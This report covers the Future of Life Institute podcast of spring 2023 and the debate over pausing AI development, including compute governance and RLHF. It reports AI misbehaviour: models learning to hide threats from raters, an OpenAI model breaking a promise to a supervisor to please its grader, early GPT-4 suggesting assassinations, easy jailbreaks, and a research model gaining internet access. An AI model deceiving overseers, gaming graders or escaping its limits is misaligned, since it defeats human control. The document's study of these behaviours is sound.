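# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, April to June 2023: the pause debate and the extinction statement

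## The podcast, its guests and the events of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. It makes grants, runs educational projects and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions.

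The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has had a podcast since 2015, according to its *Our history*. The programme's format has changed several times. FLI's *Latest Episodes* lists a 29-part series on AI from 2018 to 2020 and a 27-part series on climate change from the autumn of 2019, and includes listeners' praise for an earlier host, Lucas Perry. By 2023 the host was Gus Docker, who had studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and was active in Effective Altruism Denmark, a branch of the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good (FLI, *Gus Docker*). Docker's episodes were long conversations with one guest, accompanied by a timestamped list of topics.

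Much of the discussion concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include an asteroid that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be very capable but badly aligned.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level ability. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research and advocacy group, wrote in its newsletter in July 2023 that a generally intelligent system performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, a word also used in the interviews, means ability far beyond the human level. People defined these terms differently, and the topics the Future of Life Institute lists for 20 April include whether AGI is a useful term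 at all.

### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Later that month, FLI published the open letter that started much of that spring's debate (the "pause letter"). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In FLI's newsletter of 31 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, Akhil (2023) argued briefly for the pause on the grounds that societies need time to adapt and that many commercial laboratories have AGI as their stated goal.

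In April, twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the letter by calling for a global summit on AI (Jones, 2023, *Don't Look Up!*). In May, the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on how to oversee the technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, gave public warnings in the same weeks. On 30 May, CAIS published the "extinction statement", which said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. FLI welcomed it in its newsletter the next day (Jones, 2023, *Progress on the EU AI Act!*).

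FLI's letter called for a specific action by a small number of companies, for a stated minimum period. The CAIS statement called for a ranking of priorities and did not specify any actions. Seven of the nine episodes came out between the letter and the statement, so most of what the guests said belongs to the debate about a pause rather than the debate about the statement.

### The nine episodes

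Docker hosted all nine episodes, with seven guests. The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz's podcast about AI, introduced Connor Leahy as chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The Computer History Museum's *Maryanna Saenko* describes Saenko as a cofounder of the investment firm Future Ventures. An earlier interview on the Utilitarian Podcast introduced Joe Carlsmith as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford.

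| Date (2023) | Guest | Position at the time | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Lennart Heim | Researcher, Centre for the Governance of AI | 50 min | Monitoring, restricting and subsidising the computing power that AI needs |
| 13 April | Connor Leahy | Chief executive, Conjecture | 1 hr 37 min | GPT-4, and a proposal for AI that reasons in human-like steps |
| 20 April | Connor Leahy | As above | 52 min | The leading laboratories and the state of alignment research |
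| 27 April | Maryanna Saenko | Cofounder, Future Ventures | 1 hr 18 min | Venture capital, philanthropy and ethical technology |
| 4 May | Nathan Labenz | Host, The Cognitive Revolution | 1 hr | Testing GPT-4 for harmful behaviour; near-term dangers |
| 11 May | Nathan Labenz | As above | 1 hr 7 min | Effects of AI on growth, productivity and jobs |
| 26 May | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist, University of Louisville | 1 hr 42 min | Objections to AI safety; results on what is impossible for AI |
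| 8 June (inferred) | Dan Hendrycks | Director, CAIS | Over 2 hr 12 min | Evolutionary pressures on AI development |
| 22 June | Joe Carlsmith | Research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Over 2 hr 19 min | How people change their minds about AI risk |

The last two lengths are minimums, because they mark when the final topic begins. The date of the Hendrycks episode is also an inference, because FLI's own page for it, *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans*, has no date. The best direct evidence comes from the podcast app Metacast, where the web address of the archive page that begins with the Yampolskiy episode contains a cut-off time of 8 June 2023, 10:59. The date also fits the spacing of the neighbouring episodes, as it falls thirteen days after Yampolskiy and fourteen before Carlsmith. It is probably right, but there is less evidence for it than for the other eight dates.

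The list appears to be complete. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter of 5 July, *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (2023), lists only Yampolskiy, Hendrycks and Carlsmith as Docker's latest guests. The two issues before it cover Heim, Leahy, Saenko and Labenz, which leaves no June episode unaccounted for.

The Future of Life Institute's feed shows an episode every Thursday from 27 October 2022 to 11 May 2023, for a total of 29. Nearly all of them were parts of longer interviews, which FLI split and released over two or three weeks. Heim's discussion of chips and forecasting, for example, appeared on 30 March, just before the period this report covers, and the one on governance a week later. Saenko is the only guest in those 29 weeks with a single episode.

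After 11 May the gaps between episodes grew to about a fortnight and the episodes got much longer. FLI seems to have changed how it divided the interviews into episodes, while releasing nearly as much material per week. The six episodes from 6 April to 11 May total about 6 hours 44 minutes, or 67 minutes a week. The next three, over the following six weeks, total at least 6 hours 13 minutes, or 62 minutes a week. Time per guest also hardly changed. Labenz had 2 hours 7 minutes across two parts, and Hendrycks had a little more than that in a single episode.

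None of the nine titles mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement. The omission is most striking in the Hendrycks episode, which FLI released about nine days after Hendrycks's own organisation published the statement. The episode's topic list runs from the corporate AI race through deceptive AI to the interpretation of AI systems, but doesn't include the statement. The most likely explanation is that Docker recorded the interview before 30 May, though FLI gives no recording dates. Docker had already asked Leahy about slowing down in an episode of 26 January, two months before FLI asked people to sign the pause letter.

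The episode named after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Pausing Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out on 6 July, just outside the period and a fortnight after Carlsmith's. One of its topics is what a six-month pause would achieve. Labenz conducted the interview, and the Future of Life Institute's *Hollywood Talks AI* calls Labenz a guest host. The conversation seems to have been nearly three months old when FLI released it. Labenz's own show had released *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023), an interview with Tallinn whose chapter titles match, on 13 April, the same day FLI released the first Leahy episode. Tallinn, a founder of FLI, therefore discussed the pause at length that spring, but on another programme.

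Some of Docker's interests recur with different guests. The topic list for the second Labenz episode includes "losing contact with reality", and the lists for the Hendrycks and Carlsmith episodes both include "losing touch with reality". All three lists also include topics far from regulation, such as life without jobs (Labenz), honest AI (Hendrycks) and telling real from fake sentience in machines (Carlsmith).

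### A venture capitalist among the AI researchers

Saenko's episode has the least to do with AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Maryanna Saenko on Venture Capital, Philanthropy, and Ethical Technology* (2023) lists artificial intelligence as the fifteenth of seventeen topics, and it takes up six and a half minutes of the 78-minute conversation.

The first 42 minutes cover how venture capital works. A venture fund raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and expects a few large successes to pay for many failures. Docker and Saenko discussed failure and success, whether founders need to be overconfident, people who start one company after another, and the timing of investments. They also discussed long-term investing and the feedback investors get from their bets, which can take years to arrive. Saenko had a professional stake in long-term investing, and talked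 on another podcast episode, The Full Ratchet's *Support for Ukraine, 3 Measures for Evaluating DeepTech, a 15-year Fund Horizon*, about running a fund over fifteen years instead of the usual ten. A longer horizon suits companies that build physical things, and the FLI interview also covers the contrast between hardware and software.

The middle of the conversation was about philanthropy. It covered innovation prizes (which pay for results rather than plans), what philanthropy could learn from venture capital, how to create new markets, and how investing and philanthropy differ. These are practical questions for FLI, which makes grants itself. Docker had raised a similar question in one of the January episodes with Leahy, which discussed the best way to fund AI safety research. Towards the end, the conversation covered funding for ethics research and the usefulness of philosophy.

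The Computer History Museum biography describes the kind of technology Saenko will not back in almost the same words as one topic, "Technology preying on human frailty". It also mentions investments in nuclear fusion, bee immunology and AI for the construction industry. The topic list gives the questions and their order, and the biography gives Saenko's general outlook, but neither contains Saenko's answers to Docker, which are in the recording.

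The episode shows that FLI's podcast covered more than the pause debate. In the preceding six months, its guests had talked about nuclear command systems, toxic chemicals designed with drug-discovery software, and when humanity might meet aliens. From April to June, though, Saenko was the only guest whose main subject was not AI.

### A second airing for Leahy

Labenz's show, The Cognitive Revolution, reissued the first Leahy interview within weeks, as the bonus episode *Connor Leahy on AGI, GPT-4, and Cognitive Emulation w/ FLI Podcast* (2023). It came out on 19 May, eight days after Labenz's second appearance with Docker. The show called FLI's podcast "excellent", singled out this conversation as especially fascinating, and introduced FLI as the organisation behind the six-month pause letter. The reissue kept the order of topics but added an introduction of about two minutes, so every time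 in its topic list is roughly two minutes later than in FLI's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023).

Labenz was FLI's guest on 4 and 11 May, rebroadcast FLI's interview on his own programme on 19 May, and supplied FLI with the Tallinn conversation in July. Because the two programmes shared guests and material, agreement between them is weak evidence that wider opinion was moving the same way.

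### Recordings, topic lists and transcripts

FLI released a recording of every episode, and the recording is the only complete and authoritative version. Each episode also has a topic list, which is good evidence of what Docker and the guest discussed, in what order and for how long, but no evidence of what the guest concluded. For instance, the topic list for the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023) includes the question of how much risk society should accept, and the list for the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023) includes the question of whether AI risk is falsifiable, but neither list gives the guest's answer.

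The lists also contain errors. One topic in the Hendrycks episode is listed at 10:17:40, between topics at 1:06:04 and 1:26:32, evidently because of an extra zero. Metacast lists the Tallinn episode as 2 hours 41 minutes long, an hour longer than in FLI's feed, and gives the same implausible length for the reissued Leahy interview. The lengths in the table are more reliable. In the Saenko, Yampolskiy and first Leahy episodes, the final topic starts between three and nine minutes before the stated end. FLI's dates also need some care, since the web page of its April newsletter is dated 31 March but the issue reports on interviews from mid-April.

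Transcripts are the weakest part of the record. FLI's pages for the Saenko, Yampolskiy, Hendrycks and Carlsmith episodes have none. Machine-made transcripts exist for some other episodes, including one of the reissued Leahy interview in the Metacast app. Such transcripts contain errors, most often in names, technical terms and figures, and can omit a "not". They are good enough for following an argument, but exact phrases and numbers are best checked against the recording.

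For episodes without a transcript, the best substitute is what the guest was writing at the time. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) sets out in full the argument that was the subject of the June episode. Hendrycks posted the paper on 28 March, around the time of the pause letter, and last revised it on 18 July, so the current text dates from about six weeks after the interview.

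## Whether AI development could be paused

### What FLI asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. In the letter, FLI wrote that the pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 should start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

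FLI did not say how long the government version should last, and it set no explicit test for ending either version. The closest it came was an earlier statement that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken strictly, that condition could stop training for much longer than six months.

The threshold for a pause was also vague. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI answered in its FAQs that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some figure. FLI did not name the figure, and OpenAI had not published how much computation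 it had used to train GPT-4.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the work. Other AI research could continue. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, watermark synthetic media, certify systems, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research. FLI acknowledged in the FAQs that this work would take longer than six months.

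Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March 2023, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Connor Leahy, Docker's guest in April. The letter's page showed 33,705 signatures on 23 February 2026, but 31,810 in a copy from after 24 March 2026. FLI gives no reason for the drop. It may have removed false names, which people had added in the first days, after someone shared the letter before its release. The letter's notes cite work by two more of Docker's guests, Joe Carlsmith and Dan Hendrycks, as evidence that AI could pose profound risks.

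### The case against the letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent twenty years working on the dangers of superhuman AI, thought a six-month pause was better than none but would not sign the FLI letter calling for it. In an essay for TIME on 29 March 2023, he argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He was most concerned about what happens once a system becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance when that will happen, so a laboratory might pass that point without noticing. He believed a failure then would kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. Researchers took more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to GPT-4, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, so a six-month pause would be far too short.

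Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and track every AI chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the participating states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied this in a note of 31 March, saying that allied countries should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation but should not use nuclear weapons first.

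FLI partly answered this in its FAQs, where it wrote that a pause could channel political will towards the slower work. UNESCO had already used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics. Yudkowsky feared the opposite, that people who had just heard of the danger would conclude that a short moratorium could fix it. Here the two sides disagreed more about politics than about AI. Yudkowsky also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt his own plan. That is a reason to keep explaining the danger, but hardly a reason to reject the smaller request, which he did not oppose.

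Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the pause was unnecessary in a public conversation on 7 April, billed as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun argues that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. He expected machines to match human intelligence within the next few decades, but not soon. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. A language model trains on roughly a trillion words, which would take a person some 22,000 years to read, yet in his view it still has only a superficial grasp of the world. Ng thought AGI was perhaps 30 to 50 years away and could not see what a six-month delay so near the start would achieve.

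Yudkowsky made a similar comparison between six months and decades of work but drew the opposite conclusion. The two men disagreed about whether the danger would arrive before the work was finished. LeCun and Ng's forecast has held up poorly. By 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories were discussing how to slow down systems that help build their own successors.

Their other arguments depend less on dates. Ng thought a voluntary pause would not work among competing companies and countries, and he called a compulsory one "terrible innovation policy". *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) adds that a pause would hold back valuable products. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. But he also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research, so the training runs that FLI wanted to stop were of the kind he accepted regulating. He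 would presumably answer that regulators should act when a company releases a product, or when a small trial does real harm. That works for harms that show up in small trials and are reversible.

In reply to the point about competition, FLI argued that laboratory leaders had acknowledged the risks and would probably welcome a pause, but that each feared falling behind. It said a joint commitment would remove that pressure, and that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. Later in April, Leahy made a similar argument about China, describing its companies as far behind. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek narrowed that gap within two years with its R1 model, released in January 2025. However, if a six-month pause was too short to affect competition, it may also have been too short to change much else.

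FLI cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for doing them safely. Ng thought Asilomar had been right about DNA but was a poor guide to AI, because a government can order a company to switch off its servers but cannot recall an escaped virus. Yudkowsky had already disputed this, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system would not stay confined to computers for long.

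The third group of critics had a further grievance because FLI had cited their work. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", which warned about the harms of large language models. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In their statement of 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) named three harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduced oppression and polluted public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" because it encourages people to trust a system's output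 and to blame the machine instead of its makers.

Gebru and colleagues wanted, rather than a pause, laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including the workers who filter disturbing output and the artists whose work companies use. They saw the AI race as a set of choices made for profit, and thought that arguing over its speed took too much of it for granted.

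Bender and her coauthors went too far in claiming that FLI addressed none of the current harms. In the letter, FLI had raised propaganda, lost jobs and unelected technology leaders, and had asked for liability rules, though it had not mentioned exploited workers, data or discrimination. In the FAQs, FLI called present harms "deeply concerning", listed its work on the EU's AI Act and other rules, and denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. This answers the charge of indifference but not the main criticism, that one alarming story crowds out others in the press and in parliaments. Ng borrowed this charge and thanked Bender in his postscript, even though she and her coauthors wanted much more regulation than he did.

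### Heim's answer: govern the chips

Any pause on training runs above a threshold needs someone to measure the runs and notice cheating. Lennart Heim studies compute governance, which is an attempt to do both by controlling computing power, or compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023) has a timed list of topics for the 6 April interview but no transcript. Docker and Heim spent about nine minutes on monitoring compute, six on restricting it and seven on subsidising it, then more briefly discussed compute as a bottleneck, the United States and China, and unintended consequences. The arguments below come from Heim's other interviews and writing.

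Heim made the case at length that June in 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. According to the abstract (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), data and algorithms sit on hard drives and are easy to copy, whereas an advanced chip is a physical object that several people cannot use at once and very few companies can make. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which Heim co-wrote in 2024, describes three resulting properties of compute. It is detectable, because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a particular buyer. And it is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their use.

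The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds the run lasts. When 80,000 Hours asked whether governments could stop people from gathering that much compute, Heim called it an open question but was hopeful, because the rules would concern orders of more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. A thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips, a standard model at the time, running for 60 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, would perform about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or about thirty times as many. A limit set at GPT-4's level would therefore have left a lot of room for smaller projects.

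A government can monitor who is training what, for instance through reports from chip makers on large sales and from data centres on large customers. It can also restrict access by denying chips or computing time to some buyers, or to any training run above a limit. GovAI also describes guardrails built into the hardware, which could enforce such rules directly. Finally, a government can pay for computing time for university researchers or safety projects that could not otherwise afford it. A pause needs both monitoring and restriction, while subsidies could speed up safety work during one.

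Docker and Heim discussed unintended consequences for four and a half minutes, according to the FLI topic list, which gives no further detail. In the research paper behind the 2024 article, Heim and his coauthors warned that poorly designed compute rules could damage privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. The risk of concentrating power is awkward for supporters of a pause, because an authority that can stop anyone's training run can also favour its friends.

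Governments have adopted rules for monitoring training runs above a certain size, but none of these rules forbids a run for being too large. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The EU threshold is about half of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, so EU regulators now supervise training of the size that FLI wanted to stop. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

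The thresholds have also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed them. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models are usually too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot measure training runs well unless companies report them.

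Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 three years after its release with around 10²³ operations, or about nine days on the thousand chips in the example above. This extrapolates from an average, and real gains vary by task, but it shows why Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling that fell over time. Even a six-month pause would leave each chip about 2.4 times as effective at the same rate, unless the pause also slowed research on algorithms.

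This weakens the case for fixed thresholds more than it weakens Heim's case for chips. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Limiting a laboratory's total stock of chips would slow those experiments too, but limiting only its largest single run would not.

### Leahy on a moratorium

Leahy doubted that politics would allow even the easy version. Towards the end of the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*, Docker worried that governments might design a pause badly and halt safety research along with all other AI research. The world would then be in the same position after the pause as before it.

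Leahy said he would be extremely surprised if that happened. He argued that a ban on training anything larger than GPT-4 was the easiest kind to implement and monitor, and that it would affect only a tiny share of AI research, because so few people could or ever would train a model that large. Yet people would not accept even that ban, he said, and he thought it unrealistic that a government would be so heavy-handed as to stop mathematicians from sketching safety theory on a whiteboard.

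The reply works for theory and for experiments on existing models, which FLI's wording did not restrict. It works less well for researchers who believe they must study the next generation of systems to make them safe, and Leahy did not address that case. His "tiny sliver" has also grown. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, though such counts rely on public estimates of the kind Kaplan considers too high.

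His political judgement was right about the pause FLI had asked for, since no government imposed one and the laboratories never agreed on one. On 18 August 2026, however, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

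Ng had called it impractical to ask laboratories to slow down, but these halts show that a leading company can stop for a week or two while competing with others. They also cast some doubt on his confidence that AI would not escape. Still, gaining limited internet access is far less than overpowering humanity, and OpenAI could still shut things down, as Ng had said companies could. The halts are weaker evidence about the pause letter, because OpenAI acted alone and decided for itself when to restart, which did not test whether competitors would stop together.

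By 2026, support for slowing AI development had spread inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

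Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. FLI had proposed a single, immediate pause for everyone, whereas Amodei's wait would apply each time a laboratory made a large enough advance. Each wait would be shorter than FLI's six months, but several could add up to more. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they bind. Leahy had expected governments to resist a limit that affected only a handful of companies. By 2026 some of those companies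 were asking for limits, and some opponents of the limits distrusted the companies because they had asked for them.

### The military

Docker also asked about a future in which only militaries work on advanced AI, perhaps dangerously. Leahy was concerned about this but said he had once opposed it more strongly. He had come to think that the alternative, the existing race, was heading for certain disaster. (The machine transcript has "100% team chance", almost certainly a mishearing of "doom".) He said militaries would get involved eventually, and people who cared about safety should be there to help.

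Leahy gave two reasons why military AI development might not be worse than a race between companies. He said that armed forces in democracies have a chain of command and courts martial, and that a senator who wants a hearing can usually get one. He also said that armed forces are very conservative about what they deploy, and he liked the idea of AI that had to be as reliable as a flight control system. But he admitted that the US Department of Defense could build something far larger than GPT-4 if it set up a new Manhattan Project, and that this would be bad.

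The argument is stronger for deployment than for development. Strict tests before a system enters service do little about a danger that arises during training, and secrecy would make that danger harder for outsiders to notice. Yudkowsky allowed no military exception because he thought an uncontrolled superhuman system would kill everyone, whoever owned it.

Leahy was right that the military would become involved. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But it became involved as a customer, and the companies continued to race each other.

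## Why the guests expected advanced AI to be hard to control

Leahy signed the pause letter because he thought no existing method would keep a much more capable system under control. In the 20 April episode, Docker asked him whether the main method in use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could produce systems that were at least somewhat safe. Leahy said there was no chance.

### What a thumbs-down teaches

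RLHF starts with a language model already trained to predict text. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, as *What is Reinforcement Learning?* notes.

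In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy simplified this training to a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A model that gets a thumbs down for threatening a user might learn not to threaten users, but it might also learn not to get caught threatening them, to use fewer full stops, or to avoid the word "green". Leahy expected it to learn a mixture of many such lessons. If raters see every threat made during training, a model that never threatens anyone gets the same ratings as one that threatens only when nobody is checking, so the ratings do not favour the first. Leahy granted that the good behaviour might carry over to new situations, but complained that no theory predicted whether it would.

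Docker replied that alignment research had made little progress in the decade before 2017, and that researchers learned how these systems work only once OpenAI began experimenting with real ones. Leahy disagreed with both claims. He said the early field was "three people in the basement" with no funding, yet they clarified the basic concepts and predicted some of the problems. He considered RLHF a good way to make a product nicer but a step backwards for alignment, because people mistook it for a solution. He compared it to hiding a password file two folders deep, and said that even weak encryption would at least be an attempt at security.

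Docker then pointed out that companies leak data all the time and the world survives. Leahy said it survives because those systems cannot kill everyone. A small hole in a wall may be fine if attackers probe at random, but not if a superhuman system is searching for it. He therefore wanted a method that worked in every case. To him, the fact that users could still get ChatGPT to say forbidden things proved that OpenAI did not have one. That standard makes sense only if the first serious failure would leave no chance to recover. It was far too strict for the systems of 2023, as Leahy more or less conceded.

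### A test of the objection

Three years later, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested something close to Leahy's example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its output. The two usually coincide, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the model is following. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

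They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

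This is good evidence for the possibility that worried Leahy, since the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. But it is not a test of RLHF, because the training run aimed at capabilities, used no safety training and relied largely on automated graders. The effect also may not be general, as vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model.

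There is also evidence that good behaviour can generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations, and results improved on more than 80 per cent of the 50-plus benchmarks they used. That counts against Leahy's strongest wording, though a model that had learned to produce whatever its grader rewards could also do well on benchmarks. Docker's point about method has also held up, since Højmark and colleagues could measure the problem only because they had real models to work on. Their technique makes it less true that developers have "no idea" what training has taught.

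### Cognitive emulation

Leahy spent about an hour of his first episode discussing cognitive emulation, an alternative his company was working on. The proposal is to build bounded systems that solve problems as a person would, in steps a person can follow. Such a system would have many parts, some neural networks and some ordinary software. Each answer would come with an explanation of how the system reached it and why the user should trust it.

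Leahy called this a compromise. With fifty years to spare, he would probably have worked on the mathematical theory of agents instead. He did not expect cognitive emulation or research into the inner workings of neural networks to work in time, and he did not expect RLHF ever to work. He thought people could still change the outcome by slowing down or making an unlikely breakthrough. The leading laboratories, by contrast, are all scaling up reinforcement learning, according to Højmark and colleagues.

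### "It's too late"

Docker asked Leahy when an AI system would write a paper that a good journal would publish. Leahy said that was already possible, because reviewers are easy to fool. Docker then asked about papers that other scientists would cite. Leahy answered that by the time a system can do actual science, "it's too late". He expected little time to remain, "if any", if nobody had aligned such a system by then. He also predicted that AI would probably write correct and interesting papers before it could empty a dishwasher, and that the world would end before more than 10 per cent of cars on the street were autonomous.

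AI systems now do original research in mathematics, and in 2026 they solved problems that had been open for decades. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof without any experiment. But it is still actual science, so Leahy's condition has been met, at least in one field. The catastrophe has not followed. He was wrong if "too late" meant that people would have no time to respond at all. He may instead have meant that too little time would remain to solve alignment. That claim is still open, and he gave no number of months or years that could settle it. His claim also applied only if the system was not aligned, and people disagree about whether today's systems are. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he was still very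 worried about later ones. It is too early to judge the prediction about cars.

Leahy also left out the possibility that AI capable of research might help with safety before it became dangerous. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Leahy, however, was worried about behaviour that nobody can supervise, and Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided that difficulty by choosing faults that public benchmarks already measured.

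### Labenz and the untamed GPT-4

Nathan Labenz took part in OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-4, deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully, before the company had finished restraining it. This work and near-term dangers were among the main subjects of the 4 May episode. Labenz gave a fuller account on his own programme in November 2023, saying he had spent about two months on the work in the autumn of 2022. The early model tried to help with whatever he asked, including things that no company would want its product to do. When he asked how to slow down AI development, it eventually suggested assassinating leading people in the field. OpenAI then gave the testers a version meant to refuse harmful requests, and Labenz found it easy to get around.

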